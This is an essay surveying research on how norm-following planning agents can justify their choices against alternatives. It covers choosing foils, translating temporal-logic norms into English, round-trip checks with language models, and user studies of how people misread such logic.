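The robot needs to compare the actual trip only with the best alternative. If the lowest penalty for staying out of the aisle is 6, every other way of doing so has a penalty of at least 6, so a single comparison covers them all, whichever one the owner was thinking of.

The owner may still not recognise the trajectory the agent picks for comparison. Winikoff (2026) met this problem in an experiment in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*. BDI agents choose actions from a tree of goals and sub-goals, according to their beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff's method explains "why X instead of F?", where F is the foil, by dropping every reason that applies equally to X and F. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card for the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts. The explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card has two: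 it had its own card and preferred to use it. When the questioner names no foil, the method keeps any reason that would count against at least one possible foil.

Winikoff then showed people six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the foil was tossing the pancake instead of flipping it with a spatula. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't thought of tossing it, and that the contrastive explanation left out the reason they cared about, that the pancake was ready to flip. He recommends letting the user name the foil.

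*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) similarly criticises the Tufts work for recognising only questions of the form "why A?" and leaving the foil implicit. This describes the form accurately, but a person can name a foil by asking about something that didn't happen, as in "why didn't you buy the watch?" The paper also says that the Tufts work does not construct alternative plans and compare them with the original, but the 2020 algorithm does this in steps 3 and 4.

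Another remedy is to let people keep asking. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), the system turns each question into a constraint on the planner. A user who gets an unexpected foil can add more constraints until the plan matches what they had in mind. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the idea to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change. Its framework offers alternative plans and their costs until the user trusts the original plan. Stopping at trust seems wrong for anyone looking for mistaken norms, because a person may come to trust the plan before reaching the foil that would have exposed the mistake.

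Ties between foils cause a smaller problem. In the published dialogue about leaving with everything, the robot's foil is to buy the watch and steal the glasses. Since the robot had bought the glasses, a more natural foil would be to buy the glasses and steal the watch. The two foils have the same violation cost, and the planner picked one arbitrarily.

One could instead look for the foil closest to what happened. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, define the cause of an outcome through the smallest changes to an agent's actions that would have prevented it. Their main example is an auction in which the first bid wins, and a losing bidder wants to know how much earlier it should have bid. (They also check whether the bidder could ever find out. If it can't see the other bids, it can't tell, so the auction has to reveal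 something more.)

Closeness alone would be a poor way to choose a foil for justifying a decision. The smallest change that avoids buying the glasses is to skip the purchase and keep the rest of the trip, so the robot walks out with stolen glasses. Buying the glasses looks like a moral duty compared with that foil, even though it was a free choice compared with the best foil, buying the watch. An agent allowed to pick its foils by closeness could make many arbitrary choices look obligatory. A sensible compromise is to use the best foil and break ties by closeness.

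Where the foil begins also matters. The 2020 algorithm replans from the start of the trip. Suppose the robot has learned the spurious norm "never put anything down". On a trip to buy the glasses, with plenty of money, it picks up the watch by accident and then buys both. The owner asks why it bought the watch. On the best trip without that purchase, the robot never touches the watch. Neither that trip nor the real one breaks a norm, so the robot replies that it could have avoided buying the watch without doing worse, and the spurious norm never comes up. If the algorithm replanned from the moment after the accident, the robot could avoid the purchase only by stealing the watch or putting it back, and the norm against putting things down would appear among the foil's violations. The second comparison is much better for finding a mistaken norm.

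### What every alternative gives up

A single foil is only an example, and it can differ from the actual plan in ways unrelated to the question, as the swapped glasses and watch did. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, therefore replace the foil with a statement about all the alternatives. They define a plan property as anything that is true or false of a plan, and say that property p entails property q if every plan with p also has q. The answer to "why doesn't the plan have p?" is then a list of the desirable properties that no plan with p can have.

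To find these entailments, they compute minimal unsolvable goal subsets. Each is a set of properties that no plan can satisfy together, but dropping any one property leaves a set that some plan can satisfy. If {a, b, c} is such a set, every plan that satisfies a fails to satisfy at least one of b and c.

For the staff aisle, the relevant properties are staying out, bringing item A and bringing item B. The minimal unsolvable subsets are {stay out, bring A} and {stay out, bring B}. So the answer to "why didn't you stay out?" is that if the agent stays out, it has to leave both A and B behind. This is true whatever the weights are and whichever foil the planner finds.

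Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (also 2020), extended the method to properties written in LTL over finite trajectories. In their example, two trucks deliver three packages with limited fuel, and a user asks why the first truck stop's package doesn't arrive before another one. The answer is that with that order, either the trucks would have to load the package more than once, or one truck would have to use a road the user wanted it to avoid.

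The analysis gets much harder as the number of properties grows. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, Eifler and colleagues' best general method solved ten block-stacking problems with one temporal property, three with five properties, and none with eight. Two of the other three kinds of problem were mostly harder, but in the third the method still solved eight problems with ten properties. Eifler and colleagues judge the analysis reasonably effective for up to four or five properties. An agent with a realistic set of social norms would have many more, so someone would have to choose which ones to include.

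The method leaves out preferences because it is meant for people who find theirs hard to write down and who work out what they want by looking at successive plans. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a browser tool for this, and their first user study indicated that the dependencies were useful. For a robot that has already acted, the dependencies give only part of a justification. They show that the robot had to choose between the aisle norm and the two items, but not that it chose by comparing 5 with 6. The owner could use them to decide what the robot ought to have done, but would need the weights to see where the robot's reasoning differed from their own.

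### When the alternative was impossible

The 2020 algorithm distinguishes actions that are impossible from actions that the agent's norms forbid. The robot could not have bought both items, but it could have left with both if its norms had allowed it. An agent that didn't make this distinction could claim that anything its norms forbid is impossible, and nobody would think to dispute the norm.

But the robot doesn't explain why an alternative is impossible because, as Kasenberg and colleagues point out, their algorithm makes no attempt to find what in the environment rules it out. An owner who hears that the robot couldn't buy everything doesn't learn that it ran out of money, which is the one thing the owner could have changed. Similarly, if the owner asks the other robot why it didn't bring the two items without going into the staff aisle, it would reply that this was impossible, without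 mentioning that the aisle is the only way to reach them.

Plan properties offer a partial remedy, but only if someone thinks to include the relevant limit as a property of its own. If the three properties are "buy the glasses", "buy the watch" and "spend no more than the money provided", no plan satisfies all of them, and the answer becomes that buying both would have cost more than the robot had.

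Robotics researchers had worked on the problem earlier, starting from the user's instructions. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by Raman, Lignos and colleagues, describes a system that converts natural-language commands into a formal specification. If the robot can carry out the specification, the system builds a controller that provably does so. If not, it gives the user feedback that a non-expert can understand. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, adds explanations of the robot's actions while it carries out a task. The feedback about commands the robot can't carry out comes before it acts, when the user can still change them, whereas a justification comes afterwards.

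Whether a trip counts as impossible also depends on the robot's model of the world, because step 2 searches only the trips that this model allows. If the shop has moved the two items to a shelf by the till and nobody has updated the robot's map, the robot will mistakenly report that it couldn't have brought them without entering the aisle. The owner who has just walked past that shelf can correct the map, but only after working out that the map is wrong.

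### Chance and computing time

The planner can handle actions with uncertain outcomes, but the explanation algorithm works only in a deterministic world, where each action has one known result, because otherwise no single trajectory represents the alternative.

A single foil can misrepresent a decision made under uncertainty. The vacuum-cleaning robot damaged itself to clear up broken glass, accepting a cost of 200, because a person might walk in and get hurt. If the foil is a trajectory in which the robot leaves the glass for one step and nobody walks in, its cost is only 1 and the robot's decision looks absurd. When somebody does walk in, the cost is 40,001, and the decision appears to have prevented an injury. The robot acted on the average cost of leaving the glass, 5,001, which neither foil shows. Kasenberg and colleagues say it is unclear how best to explain such cases, especially when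 an agent has broken its norms badly through bad luck. In their slides, they suggest that an answer would need several trajectories or a probability distribution.

The other obstacle is time, because a why question can require two new planning runs, one for step 2 and one for step 3, and the running time is exponential in the number of norms. Each norm is copied for each object, so in a shop with ten items the robot's two norms become 20. Each copy has a two-state automaton, so the planner may have to consider up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations for every state of the shop. A question about one item can double that number. On their poster, Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains". The algorithm is therefore best read as a precise description of what a correct answer contains, which a practical system would have to approximate.

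### Describing a difference without giving the reason

Some methods need neither the agent's norms nor its planner. In *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019) start from two sets of trajectories and look for LTL formulas that are true of the first set and false of the second. Their program fills in seven common templates, such as "p is always true" or "if p occurs, q follows", and can join several instances of one template with "and". It samples candidate formulas at random, favouring those that separate the two sets well and have few parts.

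The researchers tested the method on six standard planning domains, with 20 trajectories in each set and a known formula separating the sets. The formulas it found correctly classified an average of 94% to 100% of the trajectories, depending on the problem, and each run took under five seconds. When they moved a quarter of the trajectories into the wrong set, average accuracy on the original sets stayed above 90%. They also tested it on 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had sorted into two groups. In one formula it found, friendly losses always stayed below 25% and the strike aircraft was never shot at. The expert found the results consistent with the aim of the exercise.

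The program usually finds many formulas that separate the two sets of trajectories, on average more than 100 in the largest problem of one domain. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a supervisor can pick out the interesting ones. But having so many valid answers rules the method out as a source of faithful justifications. Given trips that entered the staff aisle and trips that didn't, it might return "the robot eventually enters the aisle" or "the robot eventually holds item A". Both separate the trips perfectly, but neither contains the comparison of 5 with 6 that led the robot to enter. The method would be more useful to an auditor who suspects that an agent treats two groups of customers differently and wants to know how, before asking the agent why.

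When the norms are known, an owner can also ask which of them were relevant at a particular moment, rather than which ones the whole trip broke. Brindise and Langbort (2023) compute this from a finished plan and the LTL rules that constrained it. In the staff-aisle example, their method could help an owner who wants to know which norms were relevant when the robot stood at the entrance, with the aisle norm still unbroken and two items still missing from its basket.

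## Turning formulas into sentences

Comparing the robot's trip with a foil produces formulas and a list of the objects for which they fail. Few owners can read these, so the robot has to translate them into English. If the translation changes a norm's meaning, the owner will accept or dispute a rule that the robot doesn't have.

Kasenberg and colleagues' 2019 system turns formulas into sentences using fixed rules. A designer writes a short English sentence for each predicate, such as "I am holding o" for holding(o), and a name for each object and object type. The rules combine these pieces into clauses, and SimpleNLG, a software library for English grammar, handles tenses and word forms.

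### The norm against theft, step by step

The input is the norm against theft, in which ⟨o⟩ marks the counted, or "costly", variable:

⟨o⟩.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

1. Treat the counted variable as "every": ∀o.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
2. Push the negation outward. "For every object, never" means the same as "there is no object for which, at some point": ¬∃o.F(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
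3. Turn the conjunction into a clause: ¬∃o. "I eventually leave the store while holding o which I have not bought"
4. Replace the variable and its quantifier with a determiner and a noun: ¬ "I eventually leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought"
5. Drop "eventually" and apply the negation to the main verb: "I do not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought"

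In step 3, the generator puts positive predicates before negated ones. Within each group, actions come first, then things the robot is doing, then things it has done, and finally statements about anything other than the robot. The first predicate in this order, here "leave", supplies the main verb. The others become "while" clauses, except that a predicate about an object already mentioned becomes a "which" clause attached to that object. So holding(o) becomes "while holding o", and ¬bought(o) becomes "which I have not bought". A different order could produce "I have bought the watch while leaving the store", or a double negative such as "I do not not leave the store".

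One of the paper's examples is about putting down an item that the robot has not bought, but the printed clause reads "which I have bought". This is probably a typing error and not the program's output. The missing "not" reverses the meaning, but the clause is still grammatical, so a listener would have no reason to suspect it.

### The response templates

The finished clauses go into templates, one for each kind of reply.

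| Reply | What the template does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule | Adds "must" | "I must leave the store while holding everything" |
| A violation | Uses the past tense | "I did not leave the store while holding the watch" |
| A violation on the foil | Adds "would" | "I would not have left the store while holding the glasses" |
| The alternative was impossible | Uses the infinitive | "It was impossible for me to buy everything" |
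| The alternative was worse | Adds "could have" and a fixed ending about "more important rules" | "I could have left the store while holding everything, but …" |

Another template, "X is worse than Y", explains why the foil would have been worse. X stands for the foil's violations and Y for the robot's. In the shop, X is "leaving the store while holding the glasses which I have not bought", and Y is "not leaving the store while holding the watch".

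Y could mean either that the robot left without the watch or that it stayed in the store holding the watch. The owner can see that the robot came home, which rules out the second reading.

The fixed endings cause more trouble when norms have the same priority. Suppose the owner asks why the robot went into the staff aisle to fetch tea and soap. The system can end its answer by saying either that an alternative would have broken more important rules or that it would not have. The first would be false here, and the second, though true, would suggest that the robot had no reason to go in. The form "X is worse than Y" works better, giving roughly "not leaving with the tea and not leaving with the soap is worse than standing in the staff aisle", which is clumsy but correct. Adding "by my rules" would remind the owner that this is the robot's ranking and that they can dispute it.

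### What the simplifications lose

Step 1 distorts the meaning most. The errand norm requires the robot to leave with as many of the items as possible, but the robot describes it as "I must leave the store while holding everything". An owner who takes that sentence literally can't work out why the robot bought the glasses, because it would have had no reason to if the errand were all-or-nothing. Kasenberg and colleagues considered a wording such as "as little as possible" for counted variables and rejected it as needlessly complex. That seems the wrong choice for the errand, where "as many things as I can" adds only a few words. Step 1 distorts the prohibition less, since "anything" is correct, though it hides the fact that stealing two items counts as worse than stealing one.

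Dropping "eventually" is usually harmless in the past tense, because "I did not buy the watch" normally covers the whole trip. Dropping it from a rule can mislead, because "I must leave the store" may sound like an order to leave now. An owner who sees the robot browsing could then think it is breaking its rules.

When the owner asks for the robot's rules, the template joins them with "and" but omits their priorities. The owner hears two rules that seem equally important, and the robot then breaks one of them.

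### Norms the generator cannot express

The generator accepts formulas with a single G or F at the front, followed by a conjunction of predicates. Negation can apply to the whole conjunction or to individual predicates, but at least one predicate has to be positive. A predicate can mention several objects, but only one of them can be a variable.

Many context-dependent norms fit, because G(C → φ) is equivalent to G¬(C ∧ ¬φ). They come out as prohibitions, however. "Wear a badge in the staff aisle" would become something like "I must not be standing in the staff aisle while not wearing a badge". Other everyday norms don't fit at all:

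| Norm | Formula | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the watch, and don't leave before you have | ¬leave U bought(watch) | "Until" |
| Keep going back to the charger | G F charging | One temporal operator inside another |
| Leave within ten minutes | F[0,600] leave | A deadline, here in seconds |
| Always have a basket or a trolley | G(basket ∨ trolley) | "Or" |
| Never block any customer's way to any shelf | ⟨c, s⟩.G¬blocks(c, s) | Two variables in one predicate |

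Kasenberg and colleagues expect "or" to be fairly easy to add and combinations of temporal operators to be much harder. They also doubt that every formula in their language can be translated into a coherent English sentence.

A designer can sometimes avoid the limits by splitting a norm only for the robot's explanations. A watch stays bought once the robot has bought it, so ¬leave U bought(watch) is true of exactly those trips that satisfy both F bought(watch) and G¬(leave ∧ ¬bought(watch)). The robot can then answer that it must buy the watch and must not leave before it has done so. The planner should keep the original norm, because with the split version it would count two violations instead of one if the robot left without buying the watch.

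### Structured English and patterns

Any LTL formula can be translated literally into English. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, replace each operator with a fixed keyword, so G becomes "always", F becomes "eventually" and X becomes "in the next state". A parser can turn the result back into the original formula, as they confirmed on 15 million formulas.

The result is hard to follow by ear. Under their rules as printed, which contain no brackets, the norm against theft becomes "always, not leave and holding and not bought". So does a norm that the robot must never leave and must always be holding an unpaid item. The program evidently uses brackets to keep such formulas apart, since its repair step inserts missing ones, but a listener can't hear brackets. (In the 2019 study, people found a similarly literal rendering less intelligible than the pipeline's sentences.)

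A middle course is to pair each common form of norm with one well-written sentence. Engineers already use such pairings to translate English into logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes FRET, a tool that translates requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic with time limits. *Formal Consistency Checking over Specifications in Natural Languages* (2014) also uses a restricted English grammar that a program can translate into LTL. A robot could use the same pairings in reverse to produce polished sentences for deadlines and for "until".

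Quansah and Bonnah object that patterns cannot express anything outside a finite set. When norms are learned, a designer could apply the same limit to the learner, letting it consider only formulas that a pattern can turn into a sentence. Every learned norm would then be easy to state, but if the community's real norm had some other form, the learner would return the nearest formula that fitted a pattern.

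### Language models

A language model can put almost any formula into words, but the wording may be wrong. Quansah and Bonnah trained a model to write explanations from the keyword version of a formula and a definition of each predicate. The definitions let it write "lane departure detected" where the formula has only the letter p. Quansah and Bonnah report that human evaluators found the explanations fluent and accurate, but give no figures.

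Most accuracy figures are for the opposite task, turning English into formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa tested six general-purpose models from 2025 on 15 software requirements, five times each. On a single try, the models got between 63% (GPT-5 mini) and 83% (GPT-5.2) of the formulas right. Quansah and Bonnah's own system, built on a model with 3 billion parameters, produced a formula equivalent to the reference in only 27.8% of cases. Their test was much stricter, because it required equivalence to a single reference, often for deeply nested formulas, while Newcomb and Ochoa judged each formula by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement.

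The kinds of error are more useful to a builder than the totals. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed their automatic checks. In 41%, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, and 28% contained a mix-up between "until" and a related operator. English is vague about both, so a model that writes sentences from formulas is likely to have trouble with them too.

Exceptions are another weak point. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models formalised it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one did. In English, this formula reads "the override is available when neither condition holds". Most people would take that to mean it is otherwise unavailable, so the faulty formula would sound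 right. An owner could likewise fail to notice that a learned norm is missing half of its exception.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, come closer to testing the sentences themselves. They had GPT-5.2 describe formulas in English and GPT-5.4 compare each description with the instruction the formula came from, to see whether a poor match would reveal a wrong formula. The probability that a wrong formula scored worse than a right one was 0.871 for a logic of spatial relations but only 0.634 for signal temporal logic, the logic with deadlines, where 0.5 is chance. The low figure may be due to the comparing model's mistakes and the benchmark's 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, rather than to the descriptions.

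### The round-trip check

A builder can test the sentence generated from a norm φ by translating it back. A translator that has not seen φ turns the sentence into a new formula φ′, and a solver searches for a trajectory that satisfies only one of the two formulas. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the sentence passes.

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* to test language models on propositional and first-order logic. The method catches small omissions. In one of their examples, a model drops the condition "is human", which changes "some people don't depend on coffee" to "something doesn't depend on coffee". None of the 17 models they tested passed more than half the time on logical expressions with more than 20 operators. This result has little bearing on the shopping robot, because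 the models were those of 2024 and the norm against theft has only five operators.

They also estimated how often a bad sentence would pass. The model would have to write a wrong sentence, misread it, and misread it in just the way that restores the original formula. They give the probability as

(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A)p_H

where p_I is the chance of writing a correct sentence, p_A is the chance of reading a sentence correctly, and p_H is the chance that a misreading happens to restore the formula. If p_I and p_A are 0.9 and p_H is 0.1, this comes to one in a thousand.

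That is reassuring only if the mistakes are independent, and a model that both writes the sentence and reads it back can make matching ones. Suppose a robot must stay out of an aisle until an employee arrives, but the norm doesn't require that one ever arrives. This is a "weak until", whereas the U of LTL requires the employee to arrive at some point. A model could write "until" for the weak version and read it back the same way, so the sentence would pass without telling the owner which version the robot has learned. People don't share a convention for which version "until" means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people with some training in LTL to put formulas into English. Researchers got 15% wrong and students 23% to 24%, and confusing U with its weak version was a common mistake. Some answers could also hide a misunderstanding, such as "Red is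 on until Green is on", which repeats the formula almost word for word whichever meaning the writer has in mind.

The check would also miss the worst simplification in the 2019 pipeline. "Bring everything" and "bring as many as possible" are perfectly satisfied by the same trips, those on which the robot brings every item, and differ only in how they rank the trips that fall short. A solver that checks only which trajectories satisfy each formula will therefore find them equivalent. It would have to compare violation costs to detect the difference. The check also can't reveal that a sentence has left out weights and priorities, because they are not part of the formula.

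Logical equivalence also doesn't show that the predicates mean what the listener thinks. If bought(o) becomes true when the robot scans an item, before any payment, "which I have not bought" will pass the equivalence check every time and still mislead the owner. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, criticise existing benchmarks for ignoring how predicates connect to an actual environment. In tests reported in *GinSign* (2025), two earlier translators got the logical structure right in 95% to 100% of cases, but only 39% to 74% of their formulas were right when each predicate also had to refer to the correct thing.

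Some researchers instead start the check with a sentence that has no formula yet. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translated 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law into first-order logic, back into English and into logic again. Depending on the model and the body of law, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules before any repair. About 16% of the rules that passed still seemed to have changed in meaning, according to a separate, fallible model that compares sentences. This can happen when the first translation drops a condition and the later ones preserve the omission, so the two formulas still agree.

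An agent that explains its own norms can check its sentences more reliably, because it starts with the formula. If a sentence omits a condition, the formula translated back from it will normally omit that condition too, and the solver will detect the difference. The check can fail when the translator guesses the missing condition. For example, given "never leave the store with an item", a model might add "unpaid" from its background knowledge of shops. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the versions in more detail, checking clause by clause that each covers the other. For norms, this could also show the builder which condition was missing.

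### Length, numbers and follow-up questions

In the published dialogues, the robot first answers only that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The owner has to ask again to learn that the rule is about theft, and someone who trusts the robot may never ask. If the aim is to expose mistaken norms, the first answer should name the norm that determined the decision. The evidence and the details of the foil can be left for follow-up questions.

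Weights are harder to put into sentences, because the 5 for the staff aisle and the 3 for a missing item mean little to someone who has never seen the scale. The robot could instead describe when its decision would change: "If only one item had been in the staff aisle, I would have stayed out." The planner can verify this by planning that case, and the owner can judge it without knowing the weights. Deadlines should keep their numbers, because "within ten minutes" is easy to understand and "soon" would omit the limit the norm sets.

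The Tufts group's companion system, described in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), also lets a user ask follow-up questions about what the robot would do if its norms changed, so a builder can't review every answer in advance. But the norms are few and rarely change. A person can check one sentence for each norm and store it with the formula. The robot can then repeat that sentence word for word, so it only has to generate the comparisons afresh. A newly learned norm would need this check before the robot first cites it. Where no sentence is clear enough, the robot could show a picture. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws an LTL formula as a timeline for people who don't read the notation.

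## Testing whether people read the sentences correctly

A solver can check whether a program assigns a sentence and a formula the same meaning, but finding out how an owner understands the sentence requires asking people. Researchers can ask whether people like or trust the justification, whether they feel they understand it, or which trajectories they think the cited norm allows. Only the last question can catch a misreading. An owner who hears "I must leave the store while holding everything" may like the sentence and feel sure they understand it, yet wrongly think that, under this rule, leaving with one of two items is no better than leaving with none.

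In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked people to judge whether formal specifications were safe. People were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so a reader's confidence is weak evidence that they have read a specification correctly. The same researchers reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. In none of them did anyone other than the authors try to interpret the specifications.

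### The 2019 study

Kasenberg and colleagues did try their robot's sentences on people. They recruited 90 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got usable data from 89, whose average age was 35. Each participant read five transcripts of a person questioning the shopping robot. The robot's answers came in three versions, and the reported statistics imply that each participant saw only one of them:

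- Full system: the program's actual output, including its answers to follow-up questions.
- Content baseline: general replies that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible", with no mention of any particular norm.
- Surface baseline: the same content as the full system, but with formulas translated almost word for word, as in "eventually leave the store and holding the watch".

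With each transcript, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

| Statement | F(2,86) | Effect size (partial η²) | Full system against surface baseline | Full system against content baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | 14.26 (p < .001) | .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | 16.82 (p < .001) | .28 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
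| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | 5.70 (p = .005) | .12 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

F compares the variation between the three groups with the variation within them. Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with the version people read. It was about a quarter for the two ratings of understanding and about an eighth for trust. Every significant difference favoured the full system, and the two baselines did not differ significantly from each other.

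The researchers predicted that the full system would beat both baselines on the second and third statements, and the surface baseline on the first. Four of these five comparisons came out as predicted. The fifth, which compared trust in the full system and the content baseline, missed the usual .05 threshold, although the paper says the study "confirmed our hypotheses". The paper also gives no average ratings, so a reader can't tell whether people agreed that they understood the robot or only disagreed less than the other groups did.

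All three statements measured participants' opinions. No participant had to predict what the robot would do next or say whether a given trip broke a rule. The full system's transcripts included "I must leave the store while holding everything", which misdescribes the errand. A participant who took it literally could still have strongly agreed with all three statements.

The study gives even less support to the algorithm that chooses the foil and compares the violations. The full system and the surface baseline had the same content, so comparing them tests only the wording. Comparing the full system with the content baseline does test content, but the full system also gave longer answers and replied to follow-up questions, and people may have preferred having more to read. No group read a justification that was built on a badly chosen foil, or one that was fluent but false, and such justifications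 might have earned the same ratings.

### How people misread temporal logic

Designing a test of reading requires knowing which mistakes to look for. The best source is the work on LTL by Greenman and colleagues, who ran four rounds of questions over two years. In the first, 90 students in a logic course translated between LTL and English and wrote questions for each other. This round produced 177 questions and a list of 15 suspected misconceptions. The team then tried the most productive questions on 57 students from the following year's course and on 29 researchers who had met LTL before. Finally, 11 more students thought aloud as they answered, which helped separate real misconceptions from slips.

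From the second round on, participants also had to say whether a given trajectory satisfied a formula. Most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. These are some of the mistakes people made:

| Formula | Correct meaning | Misreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Red is on at the first step | Red is on at some point |
| Red → X X X Red | If red is on at the first step, it is on three steps later | The same holds whenever red is on |
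| Red U Blue | Red stays on until blue comes on, and blue does come on | Blue may never come on |
| Red U Blue | As above, and red may stay on afterwards | Red has to go off when blue comes on |
| F Red ∧ F Green | Each light is on at some point | Red comes on first, then green |

The most common misreading was that blue may never come on. Half of the students in the second round and nine of the eleven in the last made this mistake, as did a couple of the researchers.

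In a talk on the study, Greenman and colleagues show one question that reveals both misreadings of "until". They ask what (Red U Blue) ∧ G Red means. The correct answer is that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. Someone who answers "Red is always on" has forgotten that blue must come on. Someone who answers that the formula can never be satisfied thinks red has to go off. Educational psychologists use the term "concept inventory" for a test made of questions like this, where a wrong answer suggests a specific misunderstanding. For example, a child who answers 7 to 4 × 3 has probably taken × for addition.

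People had much more trouble writing formulas than reading them. Students got 47% of the formulas wrong and researchers 28%, roughly twice their error rates for translating formulas into English. An owner can listen to justifications without writing any formulas, but would have to write one to replace a norm with their own.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues followed up with *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, which is closer to the shopping robot's case because it covers finite trajectories and the robot's trips end. They collected over 3,000 responses from four groups. Two classes at a British university and 24 people recruited through a research symposium on the subject answered questions about finite trajectories. The fourth group, beginners on an American course, completed two surveys on ordinary LTL.

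| Task | British students | Symposium researchers | Beginners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether a trajectory satisfies a formula | 2–3% wrong | 8% wrong | 20–27% wrong |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% wrong | 20% wrong | 39–48% wrong |
| Write a formula | 21–25% wrong | 34% wrong | 63–66% wrong |

The groups are not strictly comparable, because they answered different numbers of questions. The researchers were also short of time, while the British students had just attended lectures on both logics and practised on the earlier test.

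Some mistakes were specific to finite trajectories. Four people read red ∧ ¬X blue as "red is on first, and blue is off at the second step", which assumes that there is a second step. The formula is also true if red is on at the first step and the trajectory ends there. Another mistake occurred in both logics. Fourteen people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red) for "red is on exactly once", but this formula is also true if red turns on and off several times before going off for good.

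These error rates don't carry over to the robot's owner, who reads English sentences and has probably never seen a formula. The list of mistakes is more useful, because several seem to come from English usage. The students used a version of LTL that wrote X as "after". Some put "after" between two clauses, as English does, and got a formula with a different meaning. "Until" has the same problem. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use the example "not(cookie) until homework-done", but a parent who says this may want the weak version, which requires only that the cookie wait.

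### "If", "all" and "or"

Psychologists had already found that logical words in English prompt people to reason in ways that work well in conversation but break the rules of logic. For example, many people told by a robot "if I am in the staff aisle, I wear a badge" would conclude that it wears no badge elsewhere. An owner who reads the norm this way will think it forbids the robot from wearing a badge outside the staff aisle, when the norm allows it.

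Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, asked whether training and a formal notation get rid of these habits. Their 120 participants all knew Z, a notation for specifying software, and had used it for 4.6 years on average. In the experiment on "if", 40 of them chose conclusions from rules written in Z. Half saw rules about shapes and colours, and half saw realistic rules, such as ones about a nuclear reactor. Given "if p then q" and told that p was true, 98% correctly concluded q. When told that q was true, up to 45% concluded p on the hardest versions, although nothing follows. When told that p was false, up to 30% concluded that q was false, which is the mistake about the badge.

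Realistic content helped in this experiment, with 90% correct against 79% for abstract content, but in the other experiments the abstract group did better on many tasks. There were also signs of belief bias, the tendency to accept a conclusion because it is believable.

The habits carried over into Z to different degrees. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997) found that many everyday errors with "all" and "some" survived. *Conditional reasoning in language and logic* (1997) reaches a similar but more qualified conclusion about "if". *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* (1997) found that the habits with "and" and "or" carried over only to a limited extent, and that the notation helped people to reason. None of these experiments tested sentences like the robot's, but they make it unlikely that untrained owners will read "if" and "all" as a logician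 would, since trained people sometimes fail to.

Rewording can help. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, suggest avoiding error-prone expressions in favour of equivalent ones. The norm against theft has two equivalent versions with "if":

- If I have not paid for something, I do not leave with it.
- If I leave with something, I have paid for it.

Suppose the robot comes home with a watch, and the owner wants to know what the norm implies. If the norm begins "if I leave with something", the owner can reason forward from the "if" to the conclusion. If it begins "if I have not paid", the owner has to reason backward. Vinter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results on "if". For realistic content, it predicts that an expert will miss the backward inference 4.4% of the time and the forward one 0.5% of the time. By the same formula, a novice would miss them about 21%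 and 2.9% of the time. These figures are for the Z notation, but a builder could test both English versions on owners in an afternoon.

### A procedure for testing comprehension

None of the studies so far asked ordinary people to read an agent's English sentence and then say what the norm allows. The following procedure would do that, using methods from the LTL research.

1. List the likely misreadings. The mistakes above are a start, but the builder should also ask outsiders to put the sentence in their own words. Greenman and colleagues used questions written by students partly because experts overlook what learners find difficult.
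2. Write each misreading as a formula, and find a trip on which it disagrees with the real norm.
3. Give people the sentence and the trips, and ask which trips keep the rule. Pictures or short stories work better than symbols. In one of Greenman and colleagues' rounds, a text notation for trajectories visibly confused people in 13 responses, and the researchers switched to pictures.
4. Compare each person's answers with the answers that each reading predicts.

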